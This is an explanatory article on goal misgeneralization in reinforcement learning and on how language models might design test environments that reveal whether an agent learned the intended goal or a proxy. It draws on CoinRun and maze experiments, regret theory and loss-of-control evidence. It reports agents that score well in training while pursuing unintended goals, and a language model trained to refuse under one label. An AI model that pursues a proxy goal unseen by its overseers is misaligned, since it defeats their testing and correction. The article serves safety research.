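# Using language models to design environments that test which goal a reinforcement-learning agent has learned

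## Why changed environments are needed to see which goal an agent learned

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which an agent trained by reinforcement learning keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations, using small video games. Later evidence has come from settings much like these. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 studies of properties that could lead to people losing control of AI systems, covering systems available up to mid-2025. It rated the evidence for goal misgeneralization "weakly plausible", a grade that describes the quality and direction of the evidence and does not estimate probability.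 The studies of this property were few, narrow in their settings, or both.

An agent that has learned the wrong goal can still earn a perfect score in training. The error becomes visible only when someone changes the environment so that the wrong goal and the intended one lead to different behaviour. Most environments allow far more changes than anyone can try. In the experiments that made the problem known, researchers chose the change by hand. Language models can now suggest changes and write them as code, but it is not yet known whether they find changes that reveal the agent's goal.

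### Agents, rewards and levels

In reinforcement learning a program, the agent, acts step by step in an environment such as a video game. At each step it receives an observation (often a small colour image of the screen), takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. In deep reinforcement learning a neural network computes the policy, and training adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The quantity that training tries to raise is the return, the sum of rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

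return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.999, a reward that arrives after 500 steps counts for about 61 per cent of the same reward at the start, so the agent does better by collecting rewards sooner. The designers express the intended goal through the reward function, but no step of training writes that goal into the network. The training algorithm uses only the rewards, so it rates two policies that earn the same rewards as equally good, even if they would behave differently in other environments.

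A level is one concrete configuration of an environment, such as a single maze with its walls and objects. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a collection of levels as one environment with an extra parameter, the context, which stays fixed within an episode but may change between episodes. The context is often just a random seed, a number that determines all of a program's random choices. In procedural generation, a program uses the seed to generate a layout, some obstacles and a background, so the same seed always gives the same level. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Procgen benchmark, a suite of 16 procedurally generated games. In its maze game, the generator picks a size between 3×3 and 25×25 and carves the corridors with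 a standard graph algorithm, so a few lines of code can produce more mazes than an agent could memorise.

### CoinRun

The best-known example of a wrongly learned goal comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced the game to measure how well agents cope with unfamiliar levels. The character starts at the far left and has to get past saws, pacing enemies and chasms to reach a single coin. Collecting the coin gives the only reward and ends the episode. The generator varies the number and type of platform sections, the crates and the obstacles, but it always puts the coin at the far right. The intended goal is "get the coin". "Go right" is a proxy goal, a different goal that calls for nearly the same behaviour in training. Both goals earn the same reward in every level, so an agent's training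 score doesn't show which one it learned. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, their agents generally ran past it to the end of the level.

### Why more levels from the same generator do not help

To guard against misleading training scores, researchers usually test an agent on levels or variations that were not used in training or in tuning the method. This held-out test is good at detecting memorisation. In the 2018 CoinRun experiments, agents trained on only 100 levels solved 99 per cent of those levels but 67 per cent of unseen ones. Agents with the same network design and an unlimited supply of levels trained on about two million, none of them from the test set, and solved 98.1 per cent of training levels and 98.3 per cent of test levels. Their generalisation gap, the training score minus the test score, was slightly below zero. That is as good a result as this test can give,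 but it does not show whether the agents learned to pursue coins or to reach the right-hand wall.

The reason takes one line of algebra. Write V(π; θ) for the expected return of policy π in level θ. Take one policy that heads for the coin and another that heads for the right-hand end, equally skilled at getting there. If the generator puts the coin at that end for every seed, then

V(π_coin; θ) = V(π_right; θ)

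for every level θ that the generator can produce. The averages over any selection of those levels are equal too, whether the selection serves for training or for testing, and whether it holds a hundred levels or all of the roughly four billion that CoinRun's seeds allow. Extra seeds reduce sampling error, but the correlation between coin and wall sits in the generator's code and every new level inherits it.

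Image classifiers show the same effect. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, moons at the top left or bottom right, and the moons were smaller. A network could therefore solve the task using at least three cues: shape, the number of white pixels, or location. All three also work on new pictures from the same source, so telling them apart requires different pictures. When the objects were moved to new places, the network's accuracy fell to chance because it had learned location. A change exposes only the shortcuts that depend on what was changed, so randomising the size would have revealed a pixel-counting rule but not a location rule.

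Which of several rules an agent learns in training depends partly on chance. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues found in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) that models with equal held-out scores can behave very differently in deployment, and that arbitrary training choices can cause these differences. Systematic preferences also matter. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour proxies that rely on simpler features or give more frequent signals than the intended goal. In either case, a designer cannot tell from the score which goal the agent learned.

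Testing which goal an agent learned therefore requires changing how the generator builds levels. Kirk and colleagues complain that seed-driven benchmarks make this hard. When the seed is the only control, an experimenter can choose how many levels the agent trains on and little else. To study one factor, such as the position of an object, the experimenter must label the generated levels or take the generator apart. Of the 55 environments they surveyed, 21 used seed-driven generation. Some of these also let the experimenter set certain factors directly, a combination they recommend. Platform games don't have to place the coin on the right, either. The 2018 work on CoinRun included a second game, CoinRun-Platforms, whose generator scatters several coins at random over the platforms. However, the researchers designed it as a harder exploration task and trained separate agents for it.

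### Telling a wrong goal from other failures

An agent may do badly in a changed environment because it learned a wrong goal, or because its skills break down there, whatever its goal. The second is called capability failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes both failures in the same agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know at the start, and in training it could often follow an expert partner that visited them correctly. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which was a capability failure. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent steered round the obstacles as skilfully as before and followed that partner, collecting one penalty after another. Its observations included the penalties, so it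 had the information needed to stop. Pursuing the wrong goal was also the worse failure, because an agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have ended with a reward of 0 or 1, well above what this agent got.

Langosco and colleagues turn the distinction into a comparison of probabilities. Let τ be the path an agent takes in the changed environment. One can ask how probable τ is if the agent is pursuing some reward function, averaged over a range of candidate functions, and how probable it is if the agent is a "device", a fixed rule with no goal behind it. Goal misgeneralization requires low reward together with

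p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

on average over the paths the policy produces. They computed both quantities in a small grid world. A path that went efficiently to the place where the goal used to be received a probability above 0.999 of coming from a goal-directed agent. A path that fell apart when the starting point moved received about 0.07. In larger environments the calculation quickly becomes intractable, and it needs a prior over possible goals that nobody knows how to choose, so in practice researchers judge from behaviour. Shah and colleagues add a condition: the agent must also be capable of the intended task in the new setting, or could become so with a little tuning. They need no claim that the network contains an explicit representation of a goal.

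Recent evidence suggests that agents in unfamiliar environments often do have goals in this behavioural sense. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes, then placed each agent in 276 kinds of maze with two objects to choose between. Training had not specified which one to choose, but a single score per object predicted which of the two an agent would reach more often in about 90 per cent of pairs not used to fit the scores. These were toy mazes, but the result supports treating "which goal did it learn?" as a question with an answer.

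A badly specified reward is a different problem from goal misgeneralization. If the designers of CoinRun had wanted the agent to collect coins but had rewarded it for distance travelled to the right, an agent that ran past a coin would score well, and the mistake would be in the reward function. In goal misgeneralization, the agent scores poorly on the same reward it was trained on when the environment changes. Shah and colleagues describe the feedback as incorrect in the first case and underspecified in the second, because several goals fit everything the agent saw in training.

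The change made for a test should be reward-irrelevant, meaning that the rule for earning reward stays the same; otherwise a low score may only show that the task is new. The agent's skills should also remain usable, and the reward function must still be trustworthy in the changed levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) assumes such a reward function in its theory, but notes that real ones may be wrong in these unusual situations. Moving a coin to a reachable platform in the middle of a level, with the reward still given on contact, meets all three conditions.

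### Three jobs for a language model

Moving the coin looks like the obvious test in CoinRun mainly because the answer is now known. Before the test, the coin's position was one fixed feature among many, along with its shape, the wall behind it, the side on which the character starts and the number of coins. Changing most of these would not show whether the agent learned to reach the coin or to run right. For example, an agent that only runs right still gets the reward if the coin at the right-hand end is purple. Shah and colleagues regard choosing what to vary as a core difficulty for any remedy based on more varied training, because someone has to anticipate every relevant kind of variety before deployment, and researchers often fail to do so even for image classification.

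A language model could do three jobs in such a test. One is to identify what to vary. From a description of the game or its code, the model would have to identify the coin's position as something that never changes in training and might matter.

Writing the variation as code is a separate job. The new generator has to place the coin where the character can reach it, keep the reward rule, and run without errors. If the coin were unreachable, every agent would score low, and a researcher could mistake this for evidence that the agents had learned the wrong goal. Hand-written generators may also produce a few unsolvable levels. Cobbe and colleagues believed that more than 99 per cent of Procgen's levels were solvable but could not strictly guarantee it.

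Someone or something must still judge which variations to keep, because a model that writes code quickly will soon produce more environments than anyone can train or test on. Some systems use a model of interestingness, which is a language model prompted to judge whether a proposed task is new and worthwhile compared with earlier ones. But an interesting task may not be useful for testing goals. A level with lava, ice and flying enemies may be new in every other respect and still have the coin at the right-hand end. A familiar level with the coin moved three platforms to the left may look dull, but it is a distinguishing level, meaning that at least one optimal policy for the proxy goal performs badly on the intended goal.

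Success at one of these jobs is no evidence of success at the others. If a researcher tells a model to move the coin and the model edits the generator correctly, the experiment has tested only coding, because the researcher supplied the idea. If a model lists the coin's position among forty suggestions, it has named the right factor, but somebody still has to select it. A system that fills an archive with varied, playable platform games has shown that it can write code and recognise variety. But platform games usually put the goal at the far end, so every game in the archive could well repeat the correlation that a test would need to break.

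The known examples can be used to test a language model because the correlation in each is documented: the coin with the right-hand end of the level and, in a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the cheese with the upper right corner. The model succeeds if the variations it names, writes or selects break those correlations while keeping the same reward rule and levels the agent can still play. Even a clear success would need careful interpretation, since the examples have been in print since 2022 and the answers may have been in the model's training data. A stricter held-out test would use wrongly learned goals that no one had described when the model was trained.

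## Theory: which changes separate the intended goal from a proxy

Moving the coin in CoinRun can reveal that an agent has learned the wrong goal, but repainting the wall behind the coin cannot. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain this difference with definitions that apply to any environment for which someone can write down the intended goal and a suspected proxy.

Each level θ fixes the settings that an environment leaves open. In a maze, these might be the layout of the walls, the cell where a mouse starts and the cell that holds the cheese. Θ is the set of all possible levels. The reward function is separate from the rest of the environment, so one can score the same behaviour by both the intended goal R and the proxy R̃.

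The expected return V(π; θ) therefore needs a superscript for the goal that supplies the rewards: V^R for the intended goal and V^R̃ for the proxy. Regret compares a policy's expected return under the intended goal with the best available in the same level:

G^R(π; θ) = max_π′ V^R(π′; θ) − V^R(π; θ)

Regret is the return of the best policy for the level minus the return of the policy under test. It is zero when the policy under test is optimal on that level and positive otherwise. If the return is low only because the cheese is far away, the best policy also gets a low return, so the regret stays small.

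A level is non-distinguishing if every optimal policy for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal:

argmax_π V^R̃(π; θ) ⊆ argmax_π V^R(π; θ)

A level is non-distinguishing if every optimal policy for the proxy also gets the best possible return under the intended goal. In such a level, neither a test score nor a training signal can penalize an agent for pursuing the proxy perfectly. A level is C-distinguishing if at least one optimal policy for the proxy gets a return under the intended goal that is more than C below the best possible. With C = 0, every level is one or the other. With a larger C, some levels are neither, because pursuing the proxy can reduce the return there, but by no more than C.

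The paper's full term is "possibly distinguishing" because several policies often serve a goal equally well, and perhaps only some of them fail.

### A mouse in a corridor

For example, a mouse starts in cell 3 of a corridor whose cells are numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, and it moves one cell per step. The intended goal gives a reward of 1 when the mouse reaches the cheese, and the proxy gives a reward of 1 when it first reaches cell 5. The discount factor is 0.9, so a mouse that reaches the cheese on step d gets a return of 0.9^(d−1). The episode continues after the mouse eats the cheese. One possible policy is to walk straight to cell 5 and stay there.

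| Cheese in cell | Best possible return | Return of the mouse that goes to cell 5 | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

When the cheese is in cell 4, it is no longer at the end of the corridor, but the regret is still zero because the mouse eats it on the way. Breaking the correlation is therefore necessary but not always enough. Moving the cheese further away does not necessarily raise the regret. Cell 1 gives a slightly lower regret than cell 2 because even the best mouse needs longer to get there. The regret also depends on where the mouse starts. If it starts in cell 1 and the cheese is in cell 2, a mouse heading for cell 5 steps on the cheese at once and its regret is zero again. The character in CoinRun starts at the far left, so a coin directly on the only route to the right would be just as uninformative.

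Recolouring the walls never separates these two goals. The start, the cheese and the possible moves stay the same, so the best routes for each goal do too. A network that has only seen grey walls might get lost between purple ones, but that would be a capability failure, not evidence about its goal.

Two details of the example affect how reliable the formal label is. First, the proxy reward doesn't depend on what the mouse does after reaching cell 5. If the cheese is in cell 2, a mouse could go to cell 5, turn round and reach the cheese on step 5, for a return of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. Its regret is then 0.34, although it pursued the proxy exactly as well as a mouse that stayed in cell 5. Second, the label depends on when an episode ends. In the mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, eating the cheese ends the episode. Under that rule, cheese in cell 4 blocks the way to cell 5, so no policy can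 earn the proxy's reward and every policy is optimal for it, even one that never moves. The level then counts as distinguishing, yet a mouse that heads right still earns the maximum return. Anyone designing a test should therefore also check what a plausible proxy-seeking agent would do in the level.

### Cosmetic changes can separate other goals

Whether a change reveals which goal was learned depends on the two goals being compared. If a mouse had learned to go to the yellow object rather than the cheese, recolouring the cheese would be a good test. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) give an especially clear example using a small language model in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They put one of two labels, "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", in front of the same multiple-choice questions and trained the model on a mixture of two characters.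 "Alice" answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, and "Bob" does the reverse.

Next they trained the model with reinforcement learning under label A only, rewarding correct answers. Accuracy under label A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, while accuracy under label B fell from 0.40 to zero. The questions were the same under both labels, so the model did not lack the ability to answer them. Asking more questions under label A would not have revealed the problem, but changing one letter did. The researchers deliberately built the two characters into the model, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary training produces such a dependence. It does show that testers cannot rule out a change just because it leaves the task the same.

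### Evidence from behaviour as well as from scores

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines a related condition, goal-environment ambiguity. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if both have the same set of optimal policies under every training distribution available to the developers. This is stricter than requiring all training levels to be non-distinguishing, which only means that any policy optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal.

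Placing the cheese in cell 4 shows the difference between the two conditions, provided the episode continues after the mouse has eaten. A mouse that wants cheese can stop there, but a mouse that wants to reach cell 5 has to go on. The two sets of optimal policies differ, so the level is non-distinguishing but not ambiguous. The score alone does not show which goal the mouse has. If the mouse stops in cell 4, an observer can conclude that it is not heading for cell 5. If it walks on, this only suggests that cell 5 is its goal, because a mouse that wants cheese could do anything after eating it.

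Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, who infer a reward function from an agent's behaviour, have studied this problem for longer. Many reward functions may explain what an agent does in one environment, and changing the environment can rule some of them out. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an example with two rewarding places, x and y. By varying the distances, an observer finds that the agent prefers y if x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, which constrains how much it values x relative to y. If the experimenter can choose any rules of movement, the number of experiments needed to identify the rewards to within ε grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states. According to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), two suitably different environments are typically enough to identify the reward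 up to an added constant if the agent chooses actions with a particular kind of randomness. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also stresses the value of observing an agent in the same state under different rules of movement.

These results suggest that a few well-chosen environments can reveal more about an agent's goal than many random ones. But they assume that the experimenter knows how to choose those environments and that the agent acts at least roughly optimally in all of them. A trained network may instead perform poorly in an unfamiliar environment.

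Researchers can test every combination of candidate factors when the factors are few and known, but most environments have no short list of known factors. Brown and Young made their 276 test mazes from all pairs of 24 objects, in four colours and six shapes, to separate the influence of colour from that of shape. Shape tended to guide the agents' choices more strongly than colour.

### The odds of finding a distinguishing level by chance

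Suppose a generator produces levels independently and a share p of them is distinguishing. The probability that n levels contain none is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If each level has a probability p = 1 per cent of separating the intended goal from the proxy, the chance that none does is about 37 per cent for 100 levels and about 5 per cent for 300. A 95 per cent chance of at least one such level takes about 3/p levels, or about 3,000 when p = 0.1 per cent. If the generator never makes a change that separates the goal from the proxy, p is zero and no level will separate them, however many are generated.

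It helps to split p into two factors: how often the generator changes the right feature, and how often the change it makes is a revealing one. Imagine a list of forty possible changes to the corridor, of which one is to move the cheese from cell 5 to cell 1, 2 or 4. If a program picks a change at random each time, and a cell at random when it moves the cheese, then

p = 1/40 × 2/3 = 1/60

and 100 levels still miss with a probability of about 19 per cent. Removing irrelevant suggestions from the list raises the first factor. Thinking about where the mouse will walk raises the second.

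The formula overstates the chance of detecting a proxy goal, for two reasons. It assumes that levels are independent, but 300 variations that a language model writes from one prompt may be near copies of each other, and then they count for far fewer than 300. It also gives only the chance that a distinguishing level is present, and the tester may still miss the difference. The agent may follow one of the proxy's harmless optimal policies in that level. Even if it fails there completely, one failure in 300 levels hardly changes the average score, so the tester has to look at levels separately and repeat the ones that look odd.

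### Why maximising expected return permits a wrong goal

The same rarity causes trouble in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe the danger as a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift, in which the share of C-distinguishing levels rises from α in training to β in deployment. The worrying case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1, because the agent then rarely or never meets a level that penalises the proxy before deployment.

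Standard reinforcement learning tries to maximise the expected return over the training levels, but a real training run stops short of the maximum by some amount ε. Returns under both goals are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. By Theorem 1, if α ≤ ε, there is a policy whose training return is within ε of the best possible. In deployment, this policy is optimal for the proxy but falls more than βC short of the best return under the intended goal.

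The proof constructs this policy. In every level it follows an optimal policy for the proxy, and in C-distinguishing levels it follows one of those that do badly by the intended goal. It loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels. In the others it can lose at most 1, and they make up only a share α of training, so

training return ≥ best training return − α ≥ best training return − ε

In deployment it loses more than C in a share β of levels, which gives the shortfall of more than βC.

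In the corridor, suppose the cheese is in cell 5 in 99 per cent of training levels and in cell 2 in the other 1 per cent. The best possible average return is 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.901. The mouse that always goes to cell 5 averages 0.891, so a training run that stops within 0.01 of the maximum may produce this mouse. If the cheese is always in cell 2 after deployment, the mouse's return is 0, when the best possible return is 1.

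When α is zero, as in CoinRun's original generator, α ≤ ε holds for ε = 0, so even perfect optimisation would not rule out the wrong goal. Friedl and colleagues prove a similar result for ambiguous training environments. They consider a training method that may produce any agent that is optimal in training, and a rival goal that diverges badly from the intended one elsewhere. The method may then produce an agent that pursues the rival goal everywhere, because the agent's behaviour in training is optimal for both goals.

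Neither result predicts which of the permitted policies training will produce. A toy model by Barzdukas and colleagues suggests what might influence this. It treats the agent as a weighted mixture of fixed policies, and training changes only the weights. Policies with less than the maximum reward eventually disappear. Among policies tied for the maximum, the one that was more likely at the start increases its lead as long as worse policies remain in the mixture. An initial tendency to run right would therefore grow during training, even though running right earns no more reward than seeking the coin.

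If distinguishing levels are rare but present, the two policies are no longer tied and the intended one wins in the end. With just two policies, the model implies that the logarithm of the ratio of their weights changes at the rate

2w₁w₂(r₁ − r₂)

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights and r₁ and r₂ the average training rewards. In the corridor the difference in reward is 0.01. If the levels with cheese in cell 2 were ten times rarer, the difference would be 0.001 and the correction would take about ten times as long. A real network does not consist of fixed policies, but the calculation makes it plausible that a finite training run would leave the wrong goal in place.

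### Why minimax regret does not

The alternative is to train against the worst case. In a game between two players, one chooses a policy to make regret small and the other, the adversary, chooses levels to make it large:

min_π max_Λ G^R(π; Λ)

Here Λ is a probability distribution over levels, and G^R(π; Λ) is the average regret over levels drawn from it. Methods that try to train agents this way are called unsupervised environment design. By Theorem 2, any policy within ε of the minimax solution is also within ε of the best expected return in deployment, for any proxy and any shares α and β.

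The proof assumes that the policy can observe which level it is in. A single policy can then behave optimally in every level by following a different plan in each, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of this minimum has a regret of at most ε under any distribution the adversary might choose, including the deployment distribution. In the corridor, the mouse that always goes to cell 5 is ruled out because the adversary can put the cheese in cell 2 and raise its regret to 1.

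This works even if nobody knows the proxy in advance. Conversely, a policy that stays within ε of the best return under every possible distribution of levels must be an approximate minimax-regret policy. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) states the guarantee in terms of skills. If both players reach an equilibrium and the rewards meet certain conditions, the agent can solve every solvable level.

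When a generator can produce impossible levels, it matters that the adversary maximises regret rather than minimises return. An adversary that minimised the agent's return would wall in the cheese. Every policy gets zero return in that level, so the agent isn't rewarded for learning anything. Regret is also zero, because even the best policy does no better, so a regret-maximising adversary gains nothing by generating the level.

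The guarantee weakens if the adversary finds only levels within η of the highest regret, in which case the bound on the deployment shortfall becomes ε + η. It also weakens if the agent cannot see everything relevant. Suppose the cheese is in cell 2 or cell 4 and the mouse cannot tell which. Whichever side it tries first, it arrives two steps late if the cheese is on the other, and its return is 0.81 instead of 1. No policy has zero regret in both levels. The adversary may then keep choosing levels where regret cannot fall any further, and learning stagnates, a problem that *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) tries to solve. Training also does not push the agent to improve in other levels where its regret is already below the amount that cannot be removed, so a proxy that slightly reduces return could survive there.

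### Two assumptions behind the guarantee

Theorem 2 holds only inside Θ, the specified space of levels. Suppose the corridor generator can vary the wall colour and the starting cell but always puts the cheese in cell 5. A mouse that always goes to cell 5 then has zero regret in every level the adversary can find. Its policy is exactly minimax-regret, but the theorem guarantees nothing about how it will perform if someone later moves the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that training can include distinguishing levels once they are identified. They acknowledge that a different approach may be needed if every level accessible before deployment is non-distinguishing.

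The reward must also be right in the unusual levels. This is easy for a mouse and a piece of cheese, since a program can check whether they are in the same cell. It is much harder in an example from Friedl and colleagues, where an AI system learns to judge whether code is correct from a human engineer's labels. All the labels in training are right, so "give the correct answer" and "give the answer the engineer would give" earn the same reward. Only code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice can separate these goals, but the engineer mislabels that code, so the reward favours the wrong goal. More searching does not help, because the adversary would measure regret with the faulty labels and, in the cases that best separate the goals, push the agent towards imitating the engineer.

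### When a language model can write new levels

In a conventional generator, a search can vary the cheese's position only if a person has made it a setting. A language model that can edit the generator's code can add that setting itself, which enlarges Θ. In the detection arithmetic, this can raise p from zero to a positive value, which extra seeds cannot do. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect more capable systems to be better at finding or creating rare, high-regret levels. In their experiments, a search algorithm prevented the agent from learning the wrong goal even with α = 0, as long as its edits could create distinguishing levels.

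A larger space makes the other conditions harder to meet. Theorem 2 would now require the adversary to find the highest regret among all the programs the model might write, most of which will be irrelevant to the agent's goal. Regret also becomes harder to measure. In a maze, a shortest-path algorithm gives the best possible return exactly, but in an arbitrary new game that return usually has to be estimated.

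High regret also has causes other than a wrong goal. An agent that pursues the coin will have high regret if it can't reach the coin because the jump is possible but extremely difficult. Bugs can also cause high regret. If new code accidentally rewards the agent for touching a wall, the best possible return goes up, and an agent that goes straight for the coin appears to be doing badly. A search that keeps the levels with the highest regret would tend to collect levels with such bugs.

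The definitions allow a quick check before anyone trains or tests an agent. Given a suspected proxy, a programmer or a language model can write two simple scripted policies, one for the intended goal and one for the proxy, and run both in each candidate level under the original reward rule. A level is worth keeping if the intended-goal script succeeds and the proxy script earns much less reward. In the corridor, where the mouse starts in cell 3, this check would keep the levels with cheese in cell 1 or 2. It would discard the level with cheese in cell 4 and every level that changes only the wall colour.

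## Controlled experiments: the changes that exposed known wrong goals

Trained networks do learn proxy goals like that of the mouse in the corridor. Langosco and colleagues showed this in four experiments with modified Procgen games, and Shah and colleagues added cases in which the change that exposed the proxy goal did not involve an object's location. In every case, some feature of the environment coincided with the intended goal throughout training, and a later change separated the two.

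| Experiment | Intended goal | Regularity in training | Revealing change | What the agent then did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Reach the coin | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin at a random place | Ran on to the right |
| Maze I | Reach the cheese | Cheese always in the upper right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Maze II | Reach the line | The only line is yellow | A red line and a yellow gem | Usually went to the gem |
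| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected keys it did not need |
| Monster gridworld | Collect apples, avoid monsters | Episodes end while monsters remain | Longer episodes | Kept collecting shields |
| Tree gridworld | Chop trees sustainably | Agent too clumsy to use up the trees | Agent becomes skilful | Chopped down almost every tree |
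| Cultural transmission | Visit spheres in the right order | Partner always knows the order | Partner follows a wrong order | Followed the partner |
| Linear expressions | Work out a sum with few questions | Every example has two unknowns | No unknowns | Asked a needless question |

Langosco and colleagues ran the first four experiments, and Shah and colleagues ran the other four. In the last experiment, a language model works from examples in its prompt, without reinforcement learning.

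### CoinRun and coins collected by accident

Langosco and colleagues trained each agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm. The agents first saw the changed levels during the test. The wrong behaviour appeared consistently in training runs with different random seeds.

An agent that ignores the coin will still touch it in some levels, because a coin in the middle often lies on the way to the right-hand end. Counting coins therefore overstates how often the agent pursues them. Langosco and colleagues corrected for this by calculating how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Their agents missed visible coins less often than this baseline, so the coin may have had some influence on them. Shah and colleagues replicated the experiment with ten training runs and a different algorithm, and found almost the same average reward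 whether the coin was visible or not.

Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents with the coin placed at random in some of the training levels. Doing this in 2 per cent of levels greatly reduced the wrong behaviour, and doing so in more levels reduced it further.

Theorem 1 did not guarantee such a quick improvement. A training run that stops within 0.02 of the maximum return could still end with an agent that always runs right, but here training usually produced a better policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later studied the same question in mazes where distinguishing levels are rare.

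### Running right or running to the wall

Moving the coin ruled out "get the coin" as the agent's goal, but left at least two other possibilities. The agent might have learned to run right, or to run to the tall wall that had always been next to the coin.

PPO trains an actor, which chooses actions, together with a critic, which estimates future return. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. Maps of the pixels that influenced the estimate highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. One would conclude from the critic alone that the agent's goal was to reach the wall.

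To test this, the researchers made the end wall permeable. An agent whose goal was to be at the wall should have stopped there or come back to it. The agent they tested ran through the wall and kept going right all 114 times it got there. The critic's estimate was highest just before the agent passed through, so the actor and the critic had learned different proxies.

The permeable wall is a second variation that is useful only after the first. If the coin stayed in front of the wall, making the wall permeable would not test whether the agent wants the coin. Even with both changes, the results fit "move away from the starting side" as well as "move right", because the character always starts on the left. Separating these goals would take another change, such as starting the character in the middle.

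A later study, *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), suggests that the network may barely represent the coin. The study let a CoinRun agent hand control to an expert when it seemed unsure what to do. The agent most often asked for help at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. The researchers also trained two controllers to decide when to call the expert. The one that received the screen image called for help 11.4 per cent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one that received only the agent's internal features called for help 6.1 per cent of the time with the coin present and 13.4 per cent without it, mostly near ledges. If those features had contained useful information about the coin, the second controller could have learned to use it. A tester therefore probably could not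 find the missing variable by monitoring the agent's own uncertainty.

### Two mazes: location and colour

In the original Procgen maze, the cheese appears at a random spot. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with the cheese always in the upper right corner. When the cheese could appear anywhere in the test, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region in that corner, and increased the region's size from 1 to 16. Larger regions improved performance in the fully random mazes, but the researchers were surprised that the agent still used location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

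Placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of CoinRun levels had helped much faster. A plausible reason is that a corner-seeking mouse needs only a short detour to reach cheese near the corner, so these mazes barely penalise the proxy goal. In CoinRun, an agent that runs past a coin in the middle of a level can lose its whole reward.

The corner was also not the agent's only goal. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese somewhere in the upper right 5×5 squares. In about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and the corner split, the network reached the cheese about 71 per cent of the time. A simple statistical model predicted with 82.4 per cent accuracy whether it would do so, using the cheese's distance from the corner and from the point where the paths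 split. Someone who tested the agent in only one maze could therefore have inferred either goal.

Mini and colleagues also found 11 channels in the network that tracked the cheese. By changing one of the 32,768 numbers in one layer, they could often send the mouse to a place they chose. This network evidently represented the object its designers cared about, unlike the CoinRun agent as Trinh and colleagues describe it, possibly because the cheese moved around a little in training and so was still worth looking for.

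The second maze experiment removed location as a clue by placing the goal, a yellow diagonal line, at random during training. In the test, the maze contained a yellow gem and a red line, and the agent went to the gem 89 per cent of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where it had to cross the line to get there). Because the training reward fits either goal, this is goal misgeneralization only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things.

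The explanation that the agent follows colour turned out to be too simple. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of this maze. They had noticed that shrinking the image to the agent's 64×64 pixels made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about 20 per cent of the time, which could have favoured the gem in the original test. After they redrew both objects to remove this difference, most of their first 100 agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line.

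When the line was green instead of red, however, many agents chose it over the yellow gem. The agents receive each image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent that had learned to find the goal in the green channel would therefore go to a green line, while one that used the red channel would go to the yellow gem. In a version with black backgrounds, the agents split roughly evenly between a red and a green line. Which channel an agent used could depend only on the random seed of its training run.

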